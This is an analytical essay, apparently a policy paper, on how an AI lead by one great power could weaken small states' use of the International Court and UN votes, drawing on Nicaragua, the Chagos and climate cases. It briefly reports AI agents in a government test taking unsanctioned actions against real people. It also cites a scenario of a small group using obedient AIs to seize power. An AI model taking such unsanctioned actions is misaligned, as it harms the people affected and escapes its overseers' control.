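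Measurements of released models show an American lead of months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten leading American models in a coding test. However, a joint British and American government evaluation found that it trailed the best American models in hacking. These comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

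### Six conditions

The levers have worked, when they have, under six conditions.

- A forum with jurisdiction. Six of the Marshall Islands' nine cases never started because the defendants had not agreed to be sued.
- Facts that can be proved. Nicaragua had sworn evidence from a former contra leader and public admissions by American officials.
- A great power that needs trade, bases or allies. Britain and the United States wanted secure use of Diego Garcia, which gave Mauritius something to offer.
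- Domestic institutions that can be moved. A governor of Oklahoma commuted a death sentence partly because of a judgment from The Hague.
- A rival power or coalition. Western governments could freeze Russia's reserves because together they controlled the banks that held them.
- Claimants and voters free to act. Nicaragua gave up its claim in 1991 under a government that depended on American goodwill.

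A weak state needs freedom of action to bring a case, and jurisdiction and proof to win a ruling. The ruling will change something only if the great power depends on others, has responsive institutions at home or faces a strong coalition. AI already affects proof and freedom of action.

### Stolen, forged and hidden evidence

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and securing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded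 in all twelve runs, typically in about fifteen hours and for $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on real software and hardware by the security company Irregular, found that the earlier of the two models solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, but none of those rated "Elite". Even so, few small foreign ministries are likely to be better protected than a network that security specialists spent months hardening.

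An intruder could read the legal strategy of a state preparing a lawsuit, identify its witnesses and learn which concessions it would accept in a settlement. Great powers have always spied on opponents, but spying on a hundred governments at once used to take a hundred teams of skilled people. If an intrusion costs a few hundred dollars, a great power could watch every delegation in the General Assembly.

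In a territorial case before the Court in the 1990s, Qatar submitted 82 documents that Bahrain challenged as forgeries, and Qatar withdrew them after experts had examined them. AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce and genuine evidence easier to deny, since a government caught on video can call the video a fake. The Court gives most weight to admissions against a state's own interest. That practice would still work for speeches made before many witnesses, but less well for leaked recordings. It is uncertain how far forgeries and false denials would mislead experienced judges, who already treat uncorroborated material with caution.

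Hidden evidence may be the greater difficulty, because the records of an AI-run operation would sit on the attacker's own computers. The Court can partly make up for missing evidence by relying on inference. In 1949 it gave Britain more freedom to use inference in its case against Albania over mines that had struck British warships, because Albania alone controlled the coast where the mines lay. Judges could reason the same way about computer records that only the defendant holds, but they have been reluctant to go far. In the same case, Britain refused to hand over some of its orders, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion against Britain.

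An attacker might also claim that its AI had acted without instructions. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. A state should not escape responsibility for a system that its officials run, any more than for a missile that goes astray. If a private company ran the system, the Court's effective control test would help the attacker, because the victim would have to show that state officials directed the operation.

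### Chips and models as a means of pressure

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, discusses ways to make states and companies keep to agreed safety standards in the Perry World House volume. Governments could make access to advanced chips and cloud computing conditional on compliance, and might switch off a violator's chips remotely. The purpose is legitimate, but a state that leads in AI could use the same tools to punish another government for a lawsuit or a vote.

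Small states have noticed this danger. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore university, quotes a developer in the region asking, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" In TalTech's *AI at the gates* (2025), an Estonian professor warns that losing access to the best chips could stall the country's development. Most governments cannot achieve full independence. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, call its costs "enormous" and list economic coercion among the ways states compete over AI.

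The American sanctions that cut judges of the International Criminal Court off from banks and online services are a small-scale precedent. The court did not back down, but a government whose hospitals depended on a foreign AI service would probably find it harder to hold out than the judges did, because its citizens would suffer too.

At present, a small state that lost access to American AI services could switch to a slightly less advanced Chinese open-weight model, provided it had chips to run it on. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot then take it back. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking for two open models it tested, but cautions that open models may take longer to match the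 most recent jumps.

### The levers under each grade

The table applies the six conditions to each lever. The column for a lead of months describes roughly what happens today. The other two columns are inferences, and the last is the least certain.

| Lever | Lead of months | Broad superiority | Decisive AI superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious case | Works as now; jurisdiction is the main obstacle | Covert acts are harder to prove, and the leader can punish the applicant cheaply | Few would dare to sue, and the leader could ignore a judgment |
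| Advisory opinion | Works as now | Still available if a majority holds; puts less pressure on the leader | Available only if the leader tolerates the vote; could still guide other states' courts |
| Assembly resolution | Works as now | Close votes may turn; large majorities probably survive | Expresses opinion only as far as voters feel safe |
| Assembly control of seats, judges and budget | Works as now | Secret ballots may not stay secret; the leader can withhold money | Control of an organisation that the leader no longer needs |
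| Enforcement by other states | Already weak against great powers | Weaker, because those states depend on the leader | None |

#### Contentious cases

An AI lead of months changes little for a weak state that wants to sue, because most great powers have already closed most routes to the Court. If a great power had broad AI superiority, the weak state could still sue over anything done in the open, such as an invasion, a tariff or a published law. It would struggle to sue over sabotage and other covert acts, and it would have to weigh any claim against the services it might lose.

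Decisive superiority would also reduce international courts' jurisdiction, because a state that needed little from others could leave treaties with disputes clauses, such as the civil aviation convention, without losing much. Cases already filed would continue, but few new ones would follow.

#### Advisory opinions

The advisory route would probably last longest, because it does not need the leader's consent and a general question about the law may not require proof of anything the leader can hide. But an advisory opinion works largely through third parties, such as the international bodies and companies that worried British officials in the Chagos dispute. Under broad superiority, many of them would rely on the leader's AI and would have a reason not to offend the leader. Under decisive superiority, their cooperation would no longer matter to the leader.

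#### Votes in the Assembly

The evidence on aid suggests that threats against voting states work best when the margin is small. AI services could be a stronger inducement than aid, because rich countries that receive no aid would also depend on the leader's AI.

Elections to the Court use a secret ballot, but this hides only what happens in the hall. Governments usually send instructions to their delegations over a network, and if the leading AI power could read them, it would know how most states meant to vote. Small states could go back to couriers and sealed letters, which would be slow but not unreasonable for a few important votes.

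#### Pressure from other states

Broad AI superiority would make it even harder for states to act together against a leading power that ignored a judgment, because each would need the leader's services more than the leader needed its business. Decisive superiority removes enforcement by definition, because it means the leader can prevail over all other states combined.

The Melians' warnings to Athens assumed that Athens could be beaten. Against a state with decisive AI superiority, they would not work as threats.

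#### The condition that might survive

Decisive AI superiority over other states does not by itself weaken the leading state's own courts, parliament or press. A democracy with that lead could still have judges who apply treaties and legislators who dislike seeing their country found in breach of the law. An international court's ruling might influence them, though the Nicaragua judgment had little visible effect on the US Congress.

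AI could also weaken those institutions from within. Governments need thousands of people to carry out a policy, and some of them leak, resign or testify. Forethought considers whether a small group could seize power by using obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy. A leading state run this way would have no foreign or domestic opponents able to use a judgment against it.

### Nicaragua in 1984

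If the United States had been only some months ahead in AI in 1984, Nicaragua's case would probably have gone much as it did. Better espionage might have revealed the plan to sue more than three days before the filing. But the American declaration required six months' notice of any change, and Nicaragua would have known from the public notice that it had to file quickly.

If a great power had broad AI superiority, weak states would first lose the ability to prove covert attacks. Suppose Nicaragua had a modern port run by computers, and the United States attacked it with AI agents instead of mines. Cranes would stop, fuel pumps would fail and ships would receive false positions. The attack would need no speedboat crews, and the CIA would not need a contra leader to claim responsibility on the radio. Nicaragua could show the damage but perhaps not who had caused it. It could still win its claim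 about the arming of the contras, because President Reagan had openly acknowledged that and thousands of fighters are hard to hide.

Congress would be the next lever lost, since its influence came from having to approve funding for the contras. Sabotage by AI might cost so little that an agency could pay for it from its ordinary budget, and legislators who had not heard of the programme could not vote it down. The price of breaking into AISI's test network covers only computing, and a real operation would also need planning and supervision, but it would still be far cheaper than an army of rebels.

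Decisive AI superiority would first remove the claimant's freedom to bring a case. The United States backed a rebel army in Nicaragua for years because it did not want to pay for an invasion. If it could have removed the Sandinistas quickly and at almost no cost, it might have done so before they filed anything. In reality, a change of government also ended the claim, but it took longer.

If there had been a judgment, it would still have had some value for other states. American superiority would not have made its rules less useful to the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Uganda, unless the United States had sided with Uganda.

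### The climate request in 2023

Vanuatu's request for an advisory opinion was a different kind of case, because it named no defendant and relied on public science. Thousands of researchers in many countries had contributed to the climate reports that the judges used. No state could have hidden that evidence, and researchers could have checked a forgery against measurements from everywhere else. Jurisdiction was not a problem either once the Assembly had voted to request the opinion.

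A leader only months ahead in AI would have had few new ways to prevent the vote. American lobbying against the 2026 follow-up resolution won over few governments.

Under broad superiority, the leader's easiest target would be the small group of governments that drafted and promoted the request. By the time of the vote in March 2023, the request had 132 sponsors. Even if all 61 other members had voted against it, the leader would have had to make 36 sponsors change sides, or 71 abstain. Threatening that many governments at once would have lost its AI companies many customers and pushed those governments towards rival suppliers. Two years earlier, when Vanuatu was looking for its first partners, a warning to fewer than twenty governments about their access to AI might have ended the campaign before most countries had heard of it.

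Such a warning might not have worked. Vanuatu resisted American pressure in 2026, though it made concessions to win votes. Under broad superiority, weak states seem likely to keep resisting but make larger concessions, since refusing would have worse consequences for them.

A state with decisive superiority could stop the request for an advisory opinion at any stage, but it might not bother. The Assembly would ask its question and the Court would answer, but the process would fail at the last step because that state would go on emitting as it chose. Dutch judges could still cite the opinion against their own government over Bonaire, because that case never depended on the superior state's consent.

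### What AI could give small states

AI might also help weak states use the levers, and some of this help is available now. A small country's foreign ministry may have only a handful of international lawyers. An AI system can search the Court's past judgments, compare the positions of dozens of governments, translate documents and test a draft for weaknesses. Lawyers still have to check the results, since models sometimes cite cases that do not exist.

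The Court's procedure makes this help more valuable than it would be in a war, where a small technical advantage can decide the outcome. Each side has the same time to speak, and judges can read only so much. A great power may have a better model, but extra computing adds less and less once both sides have found the relevant law.

AI can also make facts easier to prove. The UN investigators who studied the attacks on the Rohingya used satellite images to identify burnt villages, which took skilled analysts a long time. AI can search images of a whole country for burnt buildings, track fishing fleets that have switched off their transponders, or look for methane leaking from oil fields. A state with no navy or satellites could then document what a great power does in its waters. It would still have to buy the images, often from companies in the leading state, and the leading state could stop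 the sale.

AI hacking tools also help defenders. A commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects these abilities to spread rather than stay with one company or country. If attackers and defenders have comparable tools, a small ministry could find and fix the flaws in its own network before an intruder used them. This is plausible if the attacker's lead is a matter of months, but less reassuring under broad superiority, when the attacker's tools would be a generation better than anything the ministry could obtain.

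A small state should also be careful about whose AI it uses. If it drafts a lawsuit with a model that runs on the great power's servers, the defendant may be able to read its case. Running an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this, and a four-month lag in capability hardly matters for legal research. States could share the expense. RSIS notes that Singapore and Rwanda have already published a guide to AI for members of the Forum of Small States, a UN group. A shared legal research service would be a natural next step.

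These benefits improve a weak state's chances of proving and arguing a case, but they do not make the great power depend on that state or protect it from retaliation. They would therefore be most useful if the great power's AI lead were only a few months, and nearly useless against decisive superiority.

### What a leader would still have to buy

The other objection is that no state could do without the rest of the world. In the chapter on compliance, Brundage describes how American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Data centres and robots also need metals, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. Forethought adds that AI would increase the value of workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. A leading American AI might make its largest profits by telling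 German workers how to build better machines in German factories.

If this is right, broad superiority may be the most that any state achieves, and the levers would still work to some extent. But the argument is about whether decisive superiority is possible, and does not show that the levers would survive it. A state that still depended on Dutch machines would not meet the definition of decisive superiority unless it could seize them.

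Some states would also have more of this leverage than others. RSIS advises small states to become hard to replace in the AI industry, so that anyone who coerces them loses more. The Netherlands and Singapore can do that, but the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu have little that an AI company needs. Taiwan, which may have the most to withhold, is not a UN member and cannot vote in the Assembly or sue at the Court. States without such assets would need states that have them to act on their behalf, as The Gambia did for the Rohingya. The states that acted would risk their most valuable industry for someone else's claim.

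The leader's need for foreign suppliers also might not last. Forethought estimates that cutting off trade suddenly might reduce output to a third for a time, but notes that an economy doubling every year or faster would soon recover. A leader could also replace foreign suppliers gradually. The Netherlands could ask for a treaty with a binding disputes clause while the leader was still buying its machines, but would have much less to bargain with once the leader could build them itself.

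## Whether a dominant state would still accept courts and votes

A state with decisive AI superiority would need so little from others that it could ignore any court, but it might choose not to. Strong states have accepted legal limits when nobody could force them to, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of why.

### The argument for restraint

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) asks what a state does with the power it suddenly gains by winning a major war. It can dominate other states, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or build an order they will accept. Building such an order requires what he calls strategic restraint, meaning that the state lets institutions limit how it uses its power. The argument of the book and a later article, *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005), runs roughly as follows.

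1. A large lead makes weaker states afraid that the leader will dominate or abandon them.
2. Frightened states resist or hold back, so the leader has to threaten, pay or bargain with each of them over each issue.
3. Rules that limit the leader too make weaker states less afraid and more willing to follow.
4. Willing followers are cheaper to lead than coerced ones.
5. The leader's advantage will probably shrink one day, and rules agreed at its peak can go on protecting its interests afterwards.
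6. Other states will believe in the leader's restraint if they can watch its decisions and influence them, which is easier when the leader is a democracy.
7. A far-sighted leader therefore gives up some freedom now in return for an order that is cheaper to run and lasts longer.

Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do to the loser. These limits make losing tolerable, so the loser has less reason to fight.

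Glaser (2019) counts the idea that a powerful state can bind itself in this way among several with serious theoretical weaknesses. One difficulty is that a leading state has little reason to join an institution strong enough to stop it on a vital matter, and one too weak to do so should not reassure anyone.

### If coercion becomes cheap

The claim that willing followers are cheaper than coerced ones depends on the cost of coercion, most of which has been personnel. Military planners have often assumed that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 200,000 for a country of ten million. At $100,000 each per year, they would cost $20 billion annually. If the country would cooperate willingly in return for concessions worth $5 billion a year, the dominant state would save $15 billion a year through restraint.

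Suppose that AI systems and robots take over nine tenths of those jobs at a tenth of the cost. The remaining 20,000 people cost $2 billion a year and the machines $1.8 billion, so coercion costs $3.8 billion and is now cheaper than restraint. These figures are invented, and they leave out sabotage and the loss of what people would have contributed freely. But the comparison that favours restraint can be reversed, and nothing in Ikenberry's theory rules this out.

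AI could also make it easier to bargain with states one at a time. Ikenberry argues that general rules save a leading state the daily work of making separate deals. He gives the example of the American occupation of Iraq, where Washington had no formal alliance commitment to rely on and had to persuade each government to send troops and then to keep them there. General rules would save much less work for a state that had thousands of capable AI negotiators and could use machines in place of those troops.

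A dominant state might also stop expecting to decline, and so lose one reason to accept courts and votes. Ikenberry wrote in 2005 that the United States would have an incentive to cut its commitments only if its officials thought their dominance would last forever. That belief must have seemed unlikely at the time, and by 2025 *The End of the US-Backed International Order*, an essay by international lawyers, took the decline of American power as its key assumption. But officials with a decisive lead in AI might well think it permanent. If they had doubts, they would still have some reason to keep rules as insurance.

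On the other hand, a much richer state might make concessions more readily because it could more easily afford them, since $5 billion matters less to an economy ten times the size. But it could give away money and medicines without letting anyone sue it.

The remaining motive for accepting courts and votes has little to do with practical advantage. Ikenberry thinks Americans see the rule of law as the source of legitimate authority at home and abroad. If so, the United States might keep to rules it no longer needed. The argument does not apply to a state with a different political tradition, and it assumes that the American tradition survives the change in power.

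### The United States in 1946

The nearest historical test is the United States after the Second World War. It was the only state with nuclear weapons until August 1949, its economy was by far the largest, and its main rivals were in ruins. It still helped write the Court's Statute and then accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Senate approved the acceptance by 62 votes to 2 on 2 August 1946, and President Truman's declaration reached the UN on 26 August (Wilcox, *The United States Accepts Compulsory Jurisdiction*).

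The United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction on narrower terms than the vote suggests. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller states wanted every UN member to accept that jurisdiction automatically. The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed this, which is why acceptance is optional. The American declaration excluded disputes over matters essentially within the country's domestic jurisdiction. *Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained* explains that this exclusion would have changed nothing by itself, because the Court would have decided which matters those were. But on the Senate floor Tom Connally of Texas added the words "as determined by the United States", which let the United States decide whether the Court had jurisdiction even when it was the defendant.

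In 1957 Switzerland sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Interhandel, a Swiss company whose American shares the United States had seized during the war as German property. *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* recounts that the United States declared the sale of the shares a domestic matter. The Court avoided the issue by holding that the company had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts. Lauterpacht, the British judge, thought that a state which decides for itself whether it is bound has not accepted any obligation, so the whole American declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction was void.

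The reservation also harmed the United States when it sued Bulgaria in 1957 for shooting down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board. Bulgaria relied on reciprocity to invoke the same exception, and the United States dropped the case in 1960. Prominent Americans campaigned for the Senate to repeal the reservation, but it never did. Time magazine, reporting on the campaign, called the reservation a "self-judging escape clause" that crippled the Court.

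Yet the United States did not use the reservation against Nicaragua in 1984, even though it was looking for any argument that would end the case. Calling the mining of another country's harbours a domestic matter would have been absurd, and American lawyers evidently did not want to say so in court. Even an unlimited power to decide one's own case can be awkward to use in public. But the United States objected on other grounds, and in 1985 it ended its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction.

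This episode shows that a state with a very large lead can accept a court when nobody compels it, but it is limited evidence about a state with decisive superiority. The United States in 1946 had only a handful of atomic bombs, faced a huge Soviet army in Europe and expected others to build the bomb eventually. It also wanted allies, bases and trading partners. It therefore had all the motives in Ikenberry's theory, and even then it kept a veto in the Security Council and a way out of the Court.

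Ikenberry notes that the United States tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and other shared institutions, but in the same period dealt with East Asian countries mostly one by one. It was more dominant in Asia and wanted less there, so it had less reason to give up freedom of action. That may not be the only reason, since Europe also had several states of similar size that could form an alliance. Still, if a dominant state binds itself less where it needs less, a state that needed almost nothing would presumably bind itself very little.

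*After Victory* seems to suggest the opposite, arguing that a larger lead makes it easier for the leading state to create institutions. The two claims are compatible because a larger lead gives a state more power to set up an order on its own terms, but the state still has to want something from that order.

### Using, avoiding and replacing the law

A dominant state could try to reshape international law rather than simply obey or abandon it. In *Hegemonic International Law*, the legal scholar Detlev Vagts (2001) asks what the law would look like if it openly adapted to a hegemon, a state that leads or dominates the others. Lawyers would have to discard or seriously modify the formal equality of states and the ban on intervention. The hegemon could stay out of treaties it disliked and declare their convenient parts customary law. It could also withhold its support from a new practice, keeping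 it from becoming general enough to count as custom.

Vagts's historical example is a 1903 treaty in which Cuba, formally a sovereign state, agreed that the United States could intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain an adequate government. The vague wording favoured the stronger party, which in practice decided what "adequate" meant.

A hegemon still finds law useful, in Vagts's view, because trade needs rules and the states under its influence need to know what it expects of them. This is a good reason to think that some international law would survive decisive AI superiority, but it gives little reason to think that weak states could still use courts and votes against the dominant state. That state could publish rules for others without letting any court apply them to itself.

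*Imperial International Law* (Krisch, 2004) finds that dominant states use international law where it suits them, withdraw where it restricts them too much, and then often replace it with their own domestic law. Domestic law lets a state bind foreigners who had no part in making it, which the formal equality of states rules out in international law. American export controls on advanced chips already work this way, since foreign companies that want the chips must follow US rules on which their governments have no vote.

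Krisch (2005), in *International Law in Times of Hegemony*, also gives the best reason why a dominant state might keep an independent court. People obey a rule more readily when they think it is right, so legitimate rules need less enforcement. But Krisch argues that law can supply legitimacy only if it keeps some distance from power. If a court never ruled against the dominant state, its approval would soon add no legitimacy, so a state that wants this benefit has to risk losing some cases.

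A dominant state may have sources of legitimacy other than courts and votes. Krisch observes that states with a universal mission, such as revolutionary France, tend to care little for procedures that give everyone a say, because they believe they already know what is right. A state whose AI was curing diseases and ending shortages might think its results were justification enough, and much of the world might agree. It would then have less need for a court's approval, even if it meant well.

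### The objection to relying on goodwill

Even if the dominant state means well, obeys the Court and pays whatever damages it orders, philosophers in the republican tradition would say that weak states are still not free. ("Republican" here refers to the ideal of a republic of citizens without masters, not to the American party.) In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time without answering to anyone, even if he never does. The slave therefore has to keep the master in a good mood.

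A state that can sue only because a dominant state permits it would think carefully before bringing a case that might end the permission. It might praise the dominant state, vote with it in the General Assembly and keep quiet about its most serious complaints. An observer would see a working court and a dominant state that complied with every judgment, even though the most important cases had never been brought.

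A realist could reply, with some truth, that weak states have always depended on the restraint of strong ones and have never had the security that republican theorists demand. But the degree of dependence has varied. Mauritius could challenge Britain for years because Britain could not easily punish it and needed support from other countries. If one state had decisive superiority, weak states would have no protection except its goodwill.

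### Habits, officials and domestic courts

The best answer to the republican objection is that a government acts through officials, judges and soldiers who have rules of their own, so it can't change its mind at will as a single master could. Krisch writes that states often comply with international law because they have absorbed its norms, without weighing costs and benefits each time. His example is colonial rule, which he thought no great power's policymakers would even consider today.

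Domestic courts have sometimes enforced international law against their own government, on behalf of people whose own country could not. During the war with Spain in 1898, the American navy seized two Cuban fishing boats and sold them. In 1900, in *The Paquete Habana*, the Supreme Court held that customary law protected coastal fishing boats from capture and ordered the government to compensate the owners, even though Spain had lost the war and the fishermen had no army to back their claim.

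That judgment also shows the main weakness of this kind of protection. The Supreme Court said it would apply custom where no treaty or controlling act of the president, Congress or the courts conflicted with it, so a government that wants to break the rule can change domestic law first. Habits can change as well. In early 2026 President Trump pressed Denmark to give up Greenland, so taking over another people's territory is no longer as unthinkable as it seemed to Krisch in 2004.

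A dominant state that tried to abandon courts and votes would still face obstacles at home. Laws take time to change, officials can resign or object in public, and a new government may restore what an old one abandoned. The Melians had no such obstacles to protect them from Athens, and these obstacles would weaken if AI systems replaced most of the people who could refuse to cooperate.

### A promise before and after superiority

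Weak states would do best to obtain guarantees before any state becomes dominant. But a state that promises restraint while it needs others may have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer needs them. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

A simple example has two periods. In the first, the leading state needs help such as minerals, factories or electricity from smaller states. The leader gains 10 from this help, and the smaller states lose 3 by providing it. In return, the leader promises to obey a court in the second period. If it obeys, it will lose 6 and the smaller states will gain 6.

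| In the second period | Cost of obeying | Cost of breaking the promise | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can still retaliate | 6 | 8 | Obeys |
| The leader has decisive superiority | 6 | 1 | Breaks its promise |

If *p* is the chance that the leader gains decisive superiority, the smaller states can expect to gain

6(1 − p) − 3

which is positive only if *p* is below one half. At 60 per cent they would expect to get back 2.4 for help that costs them 3, so they should refuse. The leader then loses help worth 10, even if it sincerely intended to keep its word, because it has no way to prove that. The smaller states are worse off still if their help is what makes the leader dominant.

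Either of two changes would rescue the bargain. The leader could hand over something worth 4 in the first period instead of making a promise, which would leave the smaller states better off by 1 whatever happened later. Or it could ensure that it would lose more by breaking its word. If its own courts and voters would impose a further loss of 6, the leader would lose 7 in all by breaking the promise, so it would keep its word even with decisive superiority.

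The United States faced this problem with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side would have had to make itself vulnerable and trust the other to complete the bargain, and the plan failed.

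### What states could fix in advance

The easiest guarantee to write is a treaty clause that gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about AI and allows no reservations. It would at least remove the obstacle that stopped most of the Marshall Islands' cases. But a state could still withdraw, and six months' notice, which the United States gave in 1985, is very little in a field where companies measure their leads in months. A notice period of ten years would be better, and the clause should continue to cover conduct from before the withdrawal. Even so, a longer notice period only makes leaving unlawful for longer. In the example, the clause would help if the leader's own judges and legislators took it seriously.

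Shared control of computing power would change what the leader can do as well as what it has promised. Governments could, for instance, spread large data centres across several countries and require keys from more than one of them to run the biggest training projects. This arrangement would quickly become less effective, because chips become outdated within a few years and the leader could build new ones outside the scheme. Shared control of chip factories and chipmaking machines would probably last longer. The leader might still seize the sites, and any country with a key could use it for blackmail.

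Inspections give other states warning, which is useful only while they can still act on it. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states knew what was happening but did not stop it. Inspectors in AI laboratories would have to detect a dangerous lead well before it became decisive.

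A more unusual idea is for developers to train AI models to refuse to help with an illegal war or with spying on a state's lawyers, as a human official might. This could replace some of the human resistance that automation removes. But outsiders would need a reliable way to check what a model had learned, and the leader could train another model that would not refuse. It is also unclear who would write the rules. A model that refused orders based on its own reading of international law would alarm many people who want great powers to obey that law.

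### What governments asked for in 2026

Few of the year's proposals dealt with any of this. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI and said that a common legal framework was long overdue. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a technology affecting every state must have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects these and other statements. Smaller and poorer states disagreed with one another. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that a slowdown must not become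 "a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria objected to treating AI mainly as a danger, and Argentina opposed regulating it in advance. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa connected AI to their minerals, the kind of help that the leader in the two-period example needs early on.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. They also proposed exploring an international institution. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported the appeal.

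Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened it, argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was why France considered AI a matter for the Council. Weak states would benefit from the Council's involvement because its decisions are binding, but the United States and China could each veto any decision directed at them. Michael Kratsios repeated the American objection to global governance of AI that he had made to the Council a year earlier.

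Britain has made the most prominent proposal. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts can check developers' work; and the public can trust that AI is a force for good. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. That is surely right, but involving them also gives the two states most likely to achieve AI superiority the most influence over the text.

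| Proposal | Would a small state get a right to sue? | Would it get a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention on AI | Only if the negotiators included a disputes clause | Probably in the negotiations; afterwards it depends on the text |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Not among its main demands | Undecided, since the institution is only an idea |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | Not unless it belongs to the G20 |
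| US–China arrangement on AI incidents | No | No |
| UN global dialogue on AI | No | It can speak, but the dialogue makes no binding decisions |

The Manchester Compact addresses a different danger, that people lose control of AI altogether. Small states have good reason to want it to succeed, because an AI that nobody controlled would threaten them too. But an AI that reliably obeys its government would make it easier for that government to use its power against other states. None of the Compact's four aims limits what a state may do with AI it controls.

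Most small states have no seat in the G20, although the African Union and the European Union are members and can speak for some of them. A UN convention would suit the rest better. Türkiye and its supporters could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, and a majority could include a disputes clause that allowed no reservations. But the leading AI powers could decline to join, as the nuclear powers did with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A weaker clause that the United States and China accepted while they still needed other countries' factories and minerals might be more useful.
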